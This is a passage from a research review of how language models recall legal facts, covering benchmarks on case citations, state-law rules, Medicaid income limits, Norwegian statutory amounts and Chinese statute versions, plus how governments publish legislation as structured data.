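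Dahl and colleagues could check nine of the types against databases, and found that GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69%, PaLM 2 72% and Llama 2 88%. For the other five, all in the high group, they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but the method misses errors when the answers are consistent, so it gives only a minimum error rate. For holdings, the minimum was 63%. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked 300 of these model-written holdings by hand in *Who Checks the Citations?* and found that only 42 were right. The 300 may not be a representative sample, but the result suggests that the true error rate was well above the minimum.

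All four models are now obsolete, so the pattern of their errors matters more than the rates. They did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Part of this gap comes from the questions rather than the fame of the cases. The prompt included the case's citation, and only Supreme Court decisions appear in United States Reports, so for those cases the citation revealed the answer to "which court decided this?" Almost no model got that question wrong for Supreme Court cases. When the prompt contained no worked examples, error rates were 49% to 70% for the courts of appeals, where there are 13 possible answers, and over 80% for the 94 district courts.

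Comparing only Supreme Court cases avoids this problem, because every question has the same form. Dahl and colleagues ranked a case as more prominent if many cases cite it, especially cases that are themselves often cited. Errors fell as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2, they fell sharply above the 90th percentile.

Errors were most common on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and least common on those from 1953 to 1969. The sample ended in 2015, years before the models' training data did, so a training cutoff can't explain the errors on the newest cases. A more likely reason is that courts and commentators had had less time to write about them. The errors on the oldest cases are harder to interpret because there are two possible causes. Those cases have fewer modern readers, and they survive online mostly as scans of old print, which convert badly to text.

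The courts of appeals are an exception. The models did best on influential circuits such as the Second, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California, but worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. A court's influence among lawyers is evidently not the same as the amount of text a model has learned from. The gap between circuits was also small, with error rates ranging from roughly 68% to 76%.

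When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, each model named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century justice, which suggests that a model gives a familiar name when it lacks the right one. But PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents than for his majority opinions, so fame alone doesn't explain the errors.

### Recovering citations and checking them

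Case citations are a hard test of a model's memory because their numbers can't be worked out from the law. For example, the citation of *Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668, means that the decision starts on page 668 of volume 466 of the United States Reports.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on 23,646 questions built from 1,000 recent US opinions. In the hardest task, a model reads a description of a legal problem taken from an opinion and must list the cases the court cited. The score has the same form as ROUGE-L but counts citations instead of words, and it runs from 0 to 100. If an opinion cites ten cases and a model lists five, one of them correctly, the model scores 2 × 1 / (5 + 10) × 100, or 13.3. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 6.8.

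That is a very low score, but the marking is strict, because a relevant case counts as an error if the court did not cite it. Most models were also limited to 400 tokens, which leaves little room for a long list. Chen and colleagues therefore measured whether models could reproduce one court's choice of authorities, which few lawyers could do from memory either. More importantly, the models seldom declined to answer. In answers that scored 40 or less, 20 of the 21 models still named specific cases more than 94% of the time. Telling three open models not to guess made two of them decline more often, but none became more accurate.

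The models did much better when the prompt contained a citation or a case and they only had to check it.

| Model | Recovering citations | Finding errors in citations | Checking a cited case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8 | 44.9 | 70.4 |
| SaulLM-54B | 3.8 | 75.6 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.8 | 41.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 43.4 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.1 | 58.1 | 90.8 |

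Chen and colleagues concluded that models can often judge whether a citation looks plausible even if they can't produce it. But the last column is a doubtful measure of legal knowledge, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters that recovered almost no citations beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 at checking cases by 20 points. Some models may have scored well by using clues in the wording or by tending to give the same answer regardless of the question.

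Neither a larger model nor extra legal training improved recall much. Llama 3.1 scored 3.8 with 70 billion parameters and 1.5 with 8 billion. SaulLM-54B, which had extra training on legal text, was the best at finding citation errors but no better than the larger Llama at recovering citations. Chen and colleagues did not report results by how often other courts cite a case, so their test can't show whether the few citations that models recovered were to famous cases.

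Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 prompts for legal documents, without specifying which cases to cite. Each version had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and November 2025. The models produced over 8,000 citations, which the team looked up in two legal databases. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

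In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the work, Liu and colleagues concluded that free and low-cost models are probably not improving on this measure. The evidence covers only one company's free models, up to November 2025. The prompts imitated court filings that had contained invented citations, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use, but that would not explain why a newer model did worse than an older one on the same prompts.

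In the same experiment, the real cases GPT-3.5 cited were usually landmarks, with a median of over 500 citations from other cases. For one GPT-4o version the median was only 105, yet the GPT-4o models invented far fewer cases. A case's fame helps predict whether a given model knows it, but is much less useful for predicting how often different models invent cases.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well models with search tools could find errors planted in legal briefs, and one result does point to the quality of the text. GPT-5 caught every citation to a non-existent case but only 18.2% of wrong pincites (citations to the exact page that supports a claim). The team attributed the misses to the databases, because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. A model that learned its cases from such copies would lack those numbers too, even for famous cases. Extraction can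 make this worse, because most software treats a number in the middle of a sentence as a markup artifact, when it may be the page a lawyer needs to cite.

### Majority, minority and invented rules

Case law tests mostly measure what a model remembers. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* (ICML 2026), Doyle and Tucker instead gave models the rule and asked them to apply it. They wanted to know whether high scores on legal benchmarks come from reasoning or from familiarity. In a study of tax law, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found that contamination, meaning test material already present in the training data, can inflate scores.

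In each of three legal fields, Doyle and Tucker compared a majority rule that most states follow, a minority rule that few follow, and a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted. The fields were damages (the money a court awards), hearsay (the use of out-of-court statements as evidence) and noncompete agreements (an employee's promise not to work for a competitor after leaving). Each field had 8 to 12 short sets of facts, written so that the answer changes with the rule. A model received a fixed instruction to act as a legal expert in an exam, then one of the rules, then the facts.

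A real disagreement between neighbouring states shows how such a question can work. Suppose an employer asks a worker to sign a noncompete agreement two months after hiring and offers nothing in return. New Jersey allows this, while Pennsylvania requires some new benefit for the worker, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conflicting Noncompete Laws Create a Choice-of Law Chess Match*. An invented rule might enforce the agreement only if a notary had witnessed it. A law student could easily answer the question under any of the three rules if the prompt stated that rule. Some states differ much more. Foley & Lardner's *51 Imperfect Solutions to Noncompete Law* puts California, which bans these agreements for employees, at one end of the range and Florida, which has recently made them easier to enforce, at the other.

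Models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules, and in between on hypothetical ones. If they reasoned only from the rule they were given, they should have done equally well on all three.

A lack of training data can't explain this order alone. A minority rule appears in some statutes, opinions and law firm articles, whereas a hypothetical rule appears in none. If accuracy depended only on how much a model had read about a rule, the hypothetical rule would come last. Something else must have made the minority rule harder to apply or the hypothetical rule easier. Doyle and Tucker suggest interference, meaning that a common rule the model learned in training competes with the uncommon rule it should apply.

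This explanation is incomplete, because the majority rule contradicts the hypothetical rule too. Perhaps the model confuses a minority rule with the majority rule because the two are similar enough or appear together often enough in training text. Writers who describe a minority rule usually say how most states differ. An invented rule doesn't appear beside the majority rule in training text, so the model may rely more on the prompt. GPT-4-turbo made a similar mistake when it returned the original wording of statutes that Blair-Stanek and colleagues had altered in the prompt.

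One less interesting explanation is that researchers may word an invented rule more simply than a real one. Another is that each field had few sets of facts, so a single set accounted for 8% to 13% of the questions on a given rule. The wrong answers could help decide between the explanations, because under interference they should match the majority rule's result. Yes-or-no questions can't show this, since each has only one wrong answer.

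Two other experiments limit how far the result extends. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) used 5,314 questions that quote a passage from an opinion and ask which of five holdings fits a cited case. Replacing the case names and citations with fictional ones lowered GPT-4o's score only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. So a model doesn't need to recognize a case when the passage contains enough of the reasoning. But the legal rules in the passages were unchanged, and most were presumably common, so the experiment did not test what happens when the rule is unfamiliar.

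*Silicon Formalism* (2026), which compares AI models with human judges, gives a more direct counterexample. In its experiment, a judge had to decide which state's law governs a tort claim, a claim for harm caused by wrongdoing. Some versions included materials describing a flexible test, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The paper reports that GPT followed the law in every instance, whichever state's court was hearing the case. This suggests that strong models can follow a rule they are given, but many states use the flexible test, so it is not a rare rule.

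Search tools don't remove the difficulty either. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* tests agents that can look up sources, and every model scored 6 to 17 points lower on questions that require reconciling authority from different jurisdictions, courts or legal regimes. Those questions may simply be harder, but being able to look up each state's law didn't make them easy. In *If You Give an LLM a Legal Practice Guide* (2024), Doyle and Tucker had earlier reported that models also struggled with questions that needed detailed rules from one jurisdiction.

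### Medicaid limits from the wrong state

Questions with numerical answers can reveal more than yes-or-no questions, because a wrong number for one state may be the right number for another. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, used such questions to study Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes that states run with federal money. Each state sets income limits as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Feng asked 153 questions about the July 2025 limits for three groups (pregnant women, infants, and parents or other caretakers) in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each question defined the limit exactly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each one twice, without search and with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

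Both models gave the right limit for pregnant women and infants in 48% to 68% of answers, but the right limit for parents in only 21% to 28%. Feng then looked at the questions where a model gave the same wrong number both times.

| What the repeated wrong number matched | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| An older value for the same state | 22 | 16 |
| A standard federal figure | 8 | 6 |
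| Another state's current value | 10 | 25 |
| None of these | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 51 | 62 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gave New York's 405% as the limit for infants in New Mexico. Claude's most common error was giving an outdated value for the right state. Most of these outdated values were limits for parents, because many states set that limit in dollars. The poverty level rises every year, so a fixed dollar amount becomes a smaller percentage of it, and the percentages in old tables are soon wrong.

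Feng's most useful finding is that a scorer can easily mistake one of a state's own figures for another state's. Claude answered that Oklahoma's limit for parents was 41%. That was Oklahoma's limit in 2018, but it is also Iowa's current limit, so the model could appear to have confused the two states. Federal rules also let an applicant disregard income worth five percentage points of the poverty level, and official tables may or may not include this, so a single limit has two values that look correct. The number of apparent mix-ups therefore depends on how many of a state's own figures the scorer rules out first.

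| Figures ruled out before crediting another state | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 37 | 47 |
| Also the other way of counting the five points, and three editions of the official data book | 16 | 32 |
| The same, with every edition from 2018 to 2024 | 10 | 25 |
| Also every other number in the state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

Feng had chosen the third method before collecting the results. Even those 10 and 25 may include coincidental matches. Each kind of limit has 30 to 36 different values across the country, and Feng accepted a match under either way of counting the five points, so up to about 70 numbers could match some other state's limit. A model that guessed a plausible figure would often match one by chance.

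Feng also tested for interference by checking whether the values a model knew for one state appeared unusually often as answers for others. Neither model showed a significant effect, but only 35 states had a value that no other state shared, so the test could easily have missed a real one. The Medicaid limits are also a poor place to look for the kind of interference that Doyle and Tucker described, where a common rule displaces a rare one, because no single value applies in as many as 12% of states.

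Defects in the source text could also cause some of these errors. Official agencies and health charities publish these limits in tables with one row per state, and extraction often flattens tables. New York comes right after New Mexico in an alphabetical list. Two other errors that Feng reports also fit this explanation: GPT-5.6 Sol gave Louisiana a value from Maryland, two rows below, and Claude gave Indiana a value that matches Kentucky's, three rows below. These are only a few examples, and the similar names of New Mexico and New York could also explain that error. A better test would compare the distance between rows for all the errors with the distance expected by chance. Feng plans to release every answer.

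### Unemployment insurance in fifty states

*LaborBench* can be used to compare how well models know different states' unemployment insurance laws. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, built it from a 200-page comparison of those laws that lawyers at the US Department of Labor update every year. One question is whether a state defines "employer" differently from the federal unemployment tax law. Hariri and Ho tested models on a yes-or-no version of the benchmark, first from memory and then with sections from *StateCodes*, their collection of 1.8 million sections of state statutes and 2.2 million sections of state regulations.

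The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Three small or inexpensive models from 2024 averaged 0.48 when answering from memory, with results by state ranging from 0.316 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi. With retrieved text, scores ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas.

The range without retrieval looks like strong evidence that models know some states' law better than others, but it may mean very little. The accuracy figures imply that "yes" was the right answer to about 42% of the questions. A model that always said yes would therefore have scored 0.59, better than any of the three. F1 also depends on how often "yes" is right in each state. If *p* is that share, a model that answers by tossing a coin has an expected score of roughly

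F1 = *p* / (*p* + 0.5)

This gives 0.32 if *p* is 23% and 0.59 if it is 72%. Coin tossing could therefore produce almost exactly the reported range if the share of "yes" answers varied that much between states. Chance would add to the spread because there are only a few dozen questions per state.

Hariri and Ho found that scores for smaller states improved more when retrieval gave models the text of the law. Idaho's score rose by 0.30 and California's by only 0.05. Across the states, the correlation between population and gain was −0.40, or −0.58 without Texas, an outlier. Models may have already learned more about larger states, which have more courts, lawyers and websites, or those states' laws may be harder to interpret even with the text. Population also doesn't explain the highest and lowest scores without retrieval, since Louisiana has more people than Mississippi. Hariri and Ho tested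 2,970 other measures of state policy and institutions, and none predicted the gain after they corrected for the number of tests.

### Frequency or text quality

The best evidence for the effect of frequency is the comparison between famous and obscure Supreme Court opinions. Both appear in the same official series and on the same free sites, so the quality of the copies is unlikely to vary closely with a case's prominence, but the number of later opinions that cite and quote it does. Landmark cases are also explained in casebooks, encyclopedia articles and student notes, so Dahl and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of repetition from that of explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that this variety could matter as much as the number of copies.

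Doyle and Tucker's result also favours frequency over text quality as an explanation. The prompt contained a clean statement of the rule, so a missing or damaged copy in the training data can't explain why a model misapplied it, but the influence of a more common rule could. The number of states that follow a rule is only a rough proxy for how much text discusses it, since a minority rule in California could easily generate more text than a majority rule adopted in several small states. Their test also provides little evidence about closed-book questions, where a model must first recall which rule a state follows.

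Text quality is a more plausible explanation for the Medicaid errors. The largest group of Claude's repeated errors was outdated values, which old copies in the training data would explain, and flattened tables might have caused some of the mix-ups between states. Frequency could also be part of the cause, since old values have had longer to spread. Feng's figures don't measure text quality or frequency, so they can't show how much each contributed.

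Scarce text and badly published text are hardest to separate as causes in comparisons between states, since they tend to occur together and a state's population reflects both. States also publish their codes in different formats, with little standardization even within a single state. Partly for this reason, Hariri and Ho took their statutes from Justia, which gave every state a similar format in the retrieval test but did not change the text the models had already learned. Some training collections damage the text further. The Pile of Law, an earlier legal dataset, joined state codes together and cut them into 150 equal pieces, according to Hariri and Ho, so a cut could fall in the middle of a section.

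A training experiment could separate the causes. Hubble varied the number of copies of a text but never included a competing text. Researchers could extend its method by inventing a legal question on which fictional states disagree, inserting one state's rule 256 times and another's four times, and then asking the model about both. If the model gave the first state's rule for the second state more often than a model trained on only the four copies did, that would be interference. Damaging the layout of half the copies, or replacing some with an older version, would show how much text quality affects the answers when the number of copies stays the same.

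## Norwegian legal amounts on a given date

The Medicaid study could recognize outdated answers only by checking them against old editions of a data book. A more direct method is possible in Norway because the foundation Lovdata publishes the country's laws as open data. A program used this data to generate the 916 questions in the benchmark *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026). Each asks for a number in a statute, regulation or parliamentary decision on a stated date, such as a tax rate, a fee or an age limit. The benchmark also stores the dated history of each provision, so the scoring program can check whether a wrong answer was ever the law.

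### Sorting the wrong answers

Every question follows a fixed template, which gives the name of the amount, its legal source and a date. The model answers from memory and puts the value alone on the last line. A good example of such a value is the "basic amount", which Norway's National Insurance scheme uses to calculate pensions and benefits. It rises every May and was 118,620 kroner from May 2023, 124,028 from May 2024 and 130,160 from May 2025. If a question asked for the basic amount on 1 December 2024, the scorer would sort the possible answers like this:

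| Answer | Class |
|---|---|
| 124,028 | Correct |
| 118,620 | Outdated |
| 130,160 | Wrong: a later value |
| 124,000 | Wrong: not in the provision's history |
| A refusal, or two different numbers | Unreadable |

Nicolaysen dropped 36 questions, mostly because their date lay in the future or their source was ambiguous, which left 880. In 219 of these, the previous value is the same as the correct one, so a model relying on an old copy of the law would still get the question right. Some histories start late, so an answer sorted as "not in the history" may be a real value from an earlier period. As a check, a language model extracted 40 of the answers again and got the same values, but a sample that small can't rule out errors in up to 9.5% of the answer key.

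Nicolaysen published his hypotheses and analysis plan before running any model, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. He also founded a company that offers evaluations using these questions, which he keeps private so that they don't end up in training data.

### Few errors were old law

The first run, in October 2026, covered three Anthropic models and two small models adapted to Norwegian. The table shows the percentage of the 880 answers in each class.

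| Model | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7 | 6.5 | 46.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2 | 6.5 | 40.9 | 12.4 |
| NB-Llama 8B | 8.5 | 1.2 | 21.6 | 68.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 94.0 |
| NorMistral 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 |

Opus 5.5 gave 465 answers that were outdated or wrong. Of these, 57 (12%) were earlier values of the same provision, 49 (11%) were later values, and 359 (77%) appeared nowhere in the provision's recorded history. Sonnet 4.6's errors split in almost the same proportions. Outdated text therefore seems to account for only a small share of these errors.

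Even the outdated answers may not come from outdated text. Their median age was one year for both models, and the models gave values from after the date in question nearly as often as values from before it. Training only on old copies of the law would not produce those later values, but a model could give both if it had learned the yearly amounts without learning which year each belonged to. Many web pages state an amount without saying when it took effect, which could cause this confusion. Nicolaysen notes that the scoring can't distinguish an outdated value from a value the model had learned but attached to the wrong date.

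Old values made up a much larger share of Claude Sonnet 5.5's errors in the Medicaid study, but that study counted only wrong numbers that a model gave twice, which excluded many random guesses.

Both stronger models did much better on percentages than on amounts of money. Opus 5.5 got 70.8% of the percentages right and 32.9% of the amounts, and Sonnet 4.6 got 63.3% and 27.5%. One likely reason is that percentages change less often. Norway's standard rate of value-added tax has been 25% since 2005, so a page from 2010 still gives the right answer, whereas a 2010 page on the basic amount was right for only about a year. Percentages are also short, round numbers that a model can guess. An amount such as 124,028 has to be memorized digit by digit, and the Hubble experiments suggest that a model needs many copies of a text to memorize it.

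Some of the unexplained numbers may belong to neighbouring provisions, just as some of the Medicaid errors may have come from neighbouring table rows, but the benchmark doesn't check for this.

### A test of staleness

Nicolaysen expected models to give more outdated answers about values that took effect after their stated training cutoff, since they could have learned only the earlier ones. The first run couldn't test this because only one suitable question had an answer newer than Opus 5.5's cutoff of June 2026, and Haiku 4.5 gave no readable answer to any of the 56 questions about values newer than its cutoff.

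He therefore ran a second test with older models, whose cutoffs fell between January and August 2025. He calculated the share of each model's readable answers that were outdated, before and after its cutoff, and then combined the results. The share was 17.8 percentage points higher after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 28.9), which supported his hypothesis under the rule he had set in advance.

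A second analysis, also planned in advance, cast doubt on it. Questions about values from after the cutoff had on average about eight to ten different earlier values, compared with about six for the others, so a model that guesses is more likely to hit an old value by accident. If it picks at random from 20 plausible percentages, its guess will count as outdated 45% of the time when nine of them are earlier values and 30% of the time when six are. That is a gap of 15 points even though the model has no outdated knowledge. Models also have to guess more often about values they couldn't have seen, which widens the gap further.

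The second analysis gave every question one outdated value, the most recent one that differs from the correct answer. In the example, a random guess would now count as outdated 5% of the time in both groups. The measured difference fell to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7, which includes zero. Nicolaysen concluded that the support for his hypothesis was not robust.

The 3.9 figure may be too low, however, because the stricter count also leaves out some answers that really are outdated. In the Wikipedia experiments, models often matched versions of a page from years before their stated cutoff, partly because old wording has had longer to spread. A model that had mostly seen the 2023 basic amount would give that figure for June 2026, but the stricter count would leave it out because two newer values lie in between. Across all eight models in the second run, only 56% of outdated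 answers were the most recent differing value. The true effect could lie anywhere between the two estimates, and the data can't show where, because only 115 readable answers were for dates after a model's cutoff and 94 of them came from two models.

### Borealis 2 and its base model

If outdated text causes outdated answers, further training on a national archive could make a model worse as well as better. The National Library of Norway produced Borealis 2 by continuing the pretraining of the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4 and then fine-tuning it. The added text included newspapers, which contain many superseded amounts. In *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026), Nicolaysen tested whether Borealis 2 gives outdated answers more often than Gemma 4.

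He used 503 of the *norregel* questions, all with values that took effect before both models' stated cutoffs. Both models gave readable answers to 411. Only Borealis 2 gave an outdated answer on 10 of these, only Gemma 4 did on 11, and both did on 15. Borealis 2's rate of outdated answers minus Gemma 4's was −0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 2.5.

Nicolaysen had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 10 points was too small to matter. That margin is wide when only about 6% of the answers were outdated, but the interval is much narrower. It makes it unlikely that Borealis 2 gives more than about 40% more outdated answers than Gemma 4 on questions like these.

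For a user choosing between the two models, this means neither is noticeably more outdated. The library's training may still have affected outdated answers, because continued pretraining and fine-tuning both changed the model and their effects could have cancelled out. For example, the newspapers might have added old amounts while fine-tuning made the model more cautious about giving them. Each model also comes from a single training run, so the comparison can't measure how much the result would vary if the library trained Borealis 2 again.

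The models' low accuracy is another reason for caution. Gemma 4 answered 23 of the 503 questions correctly and Borealis 2 answered 14. Models that can give so few of the amounts correctly have little knowledge that could be out of date, and most of their answers were numbers that matched neither the current law nor an earlier one. A better experiment would continue training a stronger base model with and without the newspapers, several times each.

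Nicolaysen also compared two smaller Borealis models that differed in their use of newspaper-based tasks. He learned nothing from the comparison because the models repeated themselves so much that one gave only 41 different replies to 916 questions.

Borealis 2 did refuse more of the 503 questions than Gemma 4, 49 compared with 9. Gemma 4 more often gave a value that took effect after the date in the question. On 31 questions only Gemma 4 did so, and on 4 only Borealis 2 did. The study doesn't identify the cause of either difference, but the refusals are a problem for every comparison of error rates.

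### Guessing or declining

A model that declines to answer when unsure makes fewer errors than one that guesses, even if both have learned the same things. In the first *norregel* run, Sonnet 4.6 was 6.5 points behind Opus 5.5 in correct answers. Among readable answers only, the gap was one point, 45.9% to 46.9%. When Nicolaysen had 30 of Sonnet 4.6's unreadable answers and 30 of Haiku 4.5's checked, all 60 were refusals. But in a similar sample of unreadable answers from NB-Llama 8B, 13 were refusals and 9 contained a value in a format that the scorer couldn't read.

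The clearest comparison is between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, since Anthropic states the same training cutoff for both, August 2025. The table shows percentages from the second run. The last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of outdated or wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Outdated or wrong | Unreadable | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 8.9 | −1.0 |
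| Opus 4.6 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 0.5 | −11.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 12.8 | −8.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 93.1 | −6.0 |

The two Opus models got almost the same share right, but Opus 4.6 gave many more incorrect answers, apparently because it guessed where Opus 4.5 declined. Of the 36 questions about values newer than the cutoff, Opus 4.5 gave no readable answer to 30, and Opus 4.6 to one. Someone who saw only the error rates might conclude that Opus 4.6 had learned from worse legal text. Their training data may differ despite the shared cutoff, but a change in willingness to guess is a simpler explanation.

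The last column also has a weakness, because a model that refused every question would score 0, better than all the models listed. Haiku 4.5 gets a better score than Opus 4.6 although it supplied almost no correct amounts.

OpenAI researchers and a co-author at Georgia Tech have offered an explanation of why models guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model will make errors after pretraining wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones. They argue that these errors persist because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs a point, guessing earns

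*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

which is positive only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the makers of existing benchmarks to change their scoring, instead of adding separate tests for hallucination.

Developers can also change the reward during later training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models for saying "I don't know". The size of the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and a moderate reward cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The questions were not legal, but a developer could use the same method to make a model more cautious about statutes without changing its pretraining text.

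Leading models now differ enormously in how readily they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this on factual questions from several fields, including law. Its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20, its rate is 50%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

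These rates do not rank the models by knowledge. Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%. The rate can also change quickly between models from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. On a closed-book test on statutes, the newer of these two models would probably make far fewer errors, and little of the improvement would come from better knowledge of the law.

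The share of all questions that a model answers correctly is therefore a better guide to what it learned than its error rate, though lucky guesses raise this share and refusals can hide knowledge. For a provision whose changes are dated, the kind of wrong answer adds some information, but only if the model answers.

### Naming the version of a Chinese statute

A system that retrieves the law can select the right version by date, but a closed-book model has to recall which version applied when. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this for Chinese statutes. In one task, the model gets a version of a statute and must say when it took effect. In another, it gets a statute and a date and must say which version was in force. In the third, it must answer yes or no to whether a given version was in force on a given date.

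| Model | Date a version took effect | Version in force on a date | Yes or no: was it in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 80.6% | 58.6% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 85.8% | 60.6% | 92.9% |
| LegalOne-8B | 43.7% | 24.6% | 54.8% |
| LegalOne-8B, with reasoning | 74.2% | 47.1% | 86.9% |

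Step-by-step reasoning helped greatly with the yes-or-no questions, where a model can recall a version's dates and compare them with the date in the question. It made almost no difference for the two stronger models when they had to name the version themselves. The best score on the naming task was 60.6%.

On average, 85% of the errors in naming a version had the right statute but the wrong version label, such as the "2009 Amendment" of the Arbitration Law. Like the Norwegian amounts, this suggests that models often get the subject of a question right but not its history. The Chinese test measures something narrower, however, because a model could correctly state what an article said in 2010 and still get the amendment's label wrong, or name the right version without being able to state any of its text.

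The models also made different kinds of label errors. Without reasoning, 60% of GPT-5.4's label errors were missing labels, while 53% of those made by LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal text, were labels added where none belonged. Li and colleagues interpret this as caution in GPT-5.4 and overconfidence in LegalOne-8B. With reasoning, each model shifted towards the other's kind of error. GPT-5.4's missing labels fell to 30% of its label errors and its invented labels rose from 8% to 19%, while LegalOne-8B's invented labels fell to 18% and its missing labels rose from under 1% to 50%.

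The instructions told the models to give only a statute's name if the original version was in force, so a model that left out the label was giving a definite, wrong answer. The omissions may therefore not have been a sign of caution. The training text could have encouraged them, since lawyers and journalists usually refer to a statute by name alone, such as "the Arbitration Law", without saying which version they mean.

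## How governments publish the law

Lawyers often don't say which version of a statute they mean, but official publishers usually record the version. The United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Germany publish national legislation as XML, a format that labels each piece of a text, such as a paragraph, a number or a date. Using these files in a training corpus could avoid many of the defects of ordinary web copies. But the files differ in what they label and how far back they go, and web crawls mostly collect the pages written for human readers instead.

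### Four national publishers

The table compares the main online collection of statutes in each country.

| | United States (US Code) | United Kingdom (legislation.gov.uk) | Norway (Lovdata) | Germany (Gesetze im Internet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | XML, XHTML, PDF | XML, HTML, PDF; some old Acts only as PDF | XML, HTML | XML, HTML, PDF |
| Smallest unit with its own address | Up to eight levels below a section | Lettered paragraph within a subsection | Section | Section |
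| Past versions | Files since July 2013 | Dated versions, often from 1991 | Gazette of new laws since 2001 | None |
| Legal status | Evidence of the law, stronger for some titles | Official for new Acts; revised text is editorial | Official for the gazette; consolidated text is editorial | Unofficial; the gazette is official |
| Bulk access | One file for the whole Code | Programming interface and update feeds | Compressed files | One XML file per law |
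| Reuse | No federal copyright | Open Government Licence | Norwegian open data licence | No copyright in statutes |

Consolidated text usually has less legal authority than the amending acts behind it. In the United States, a 1947 statute makes the US Code "prima facie" evidence of the law, so a court accepts the text unless someone shows that Congress enacted something different. The text has full authority only in titles that Congress has enacted as a whole, about half of them according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features*. Congress has enacted Title 28, which contains the diversity jurisdiction rule, in this way, but not Title 29, which contains the overtime exemption for computer workers. If the Code's version of the exemption differed from the Act that Congress passed, the Act would prevail.

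The Office of the Law Revision Counsel updates the United States Code in "release points", each named after the last public law it includes. The release point for 15 March 2025, for example, is Public Law 119-4. The office produces the printed, HTML and XML versions from the same data, but warns that it can't vouch for the data's accuracy once others have changed and republished it, as the free legal sites do.

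Federal regulations have an official annual edition and an online version, the eCFR, which editors update daily. According to the eCFR's *Reader Aids*, the online version is not an official legal edition, but it can show the regulations as they stood on any date since January 2017. The eCFR also lists its editors' mistakes, with the dates each one appeared and was corrected. A crawler that visited a page between those dates would have saved the mistake, and nothing on the saved page would reveal it. According to the *Legal Status* page of the Federal Register, the daily journal of new regulations, the structured XML text on FederalRegister.gov is also unofficial, but each document links to its official PDF.

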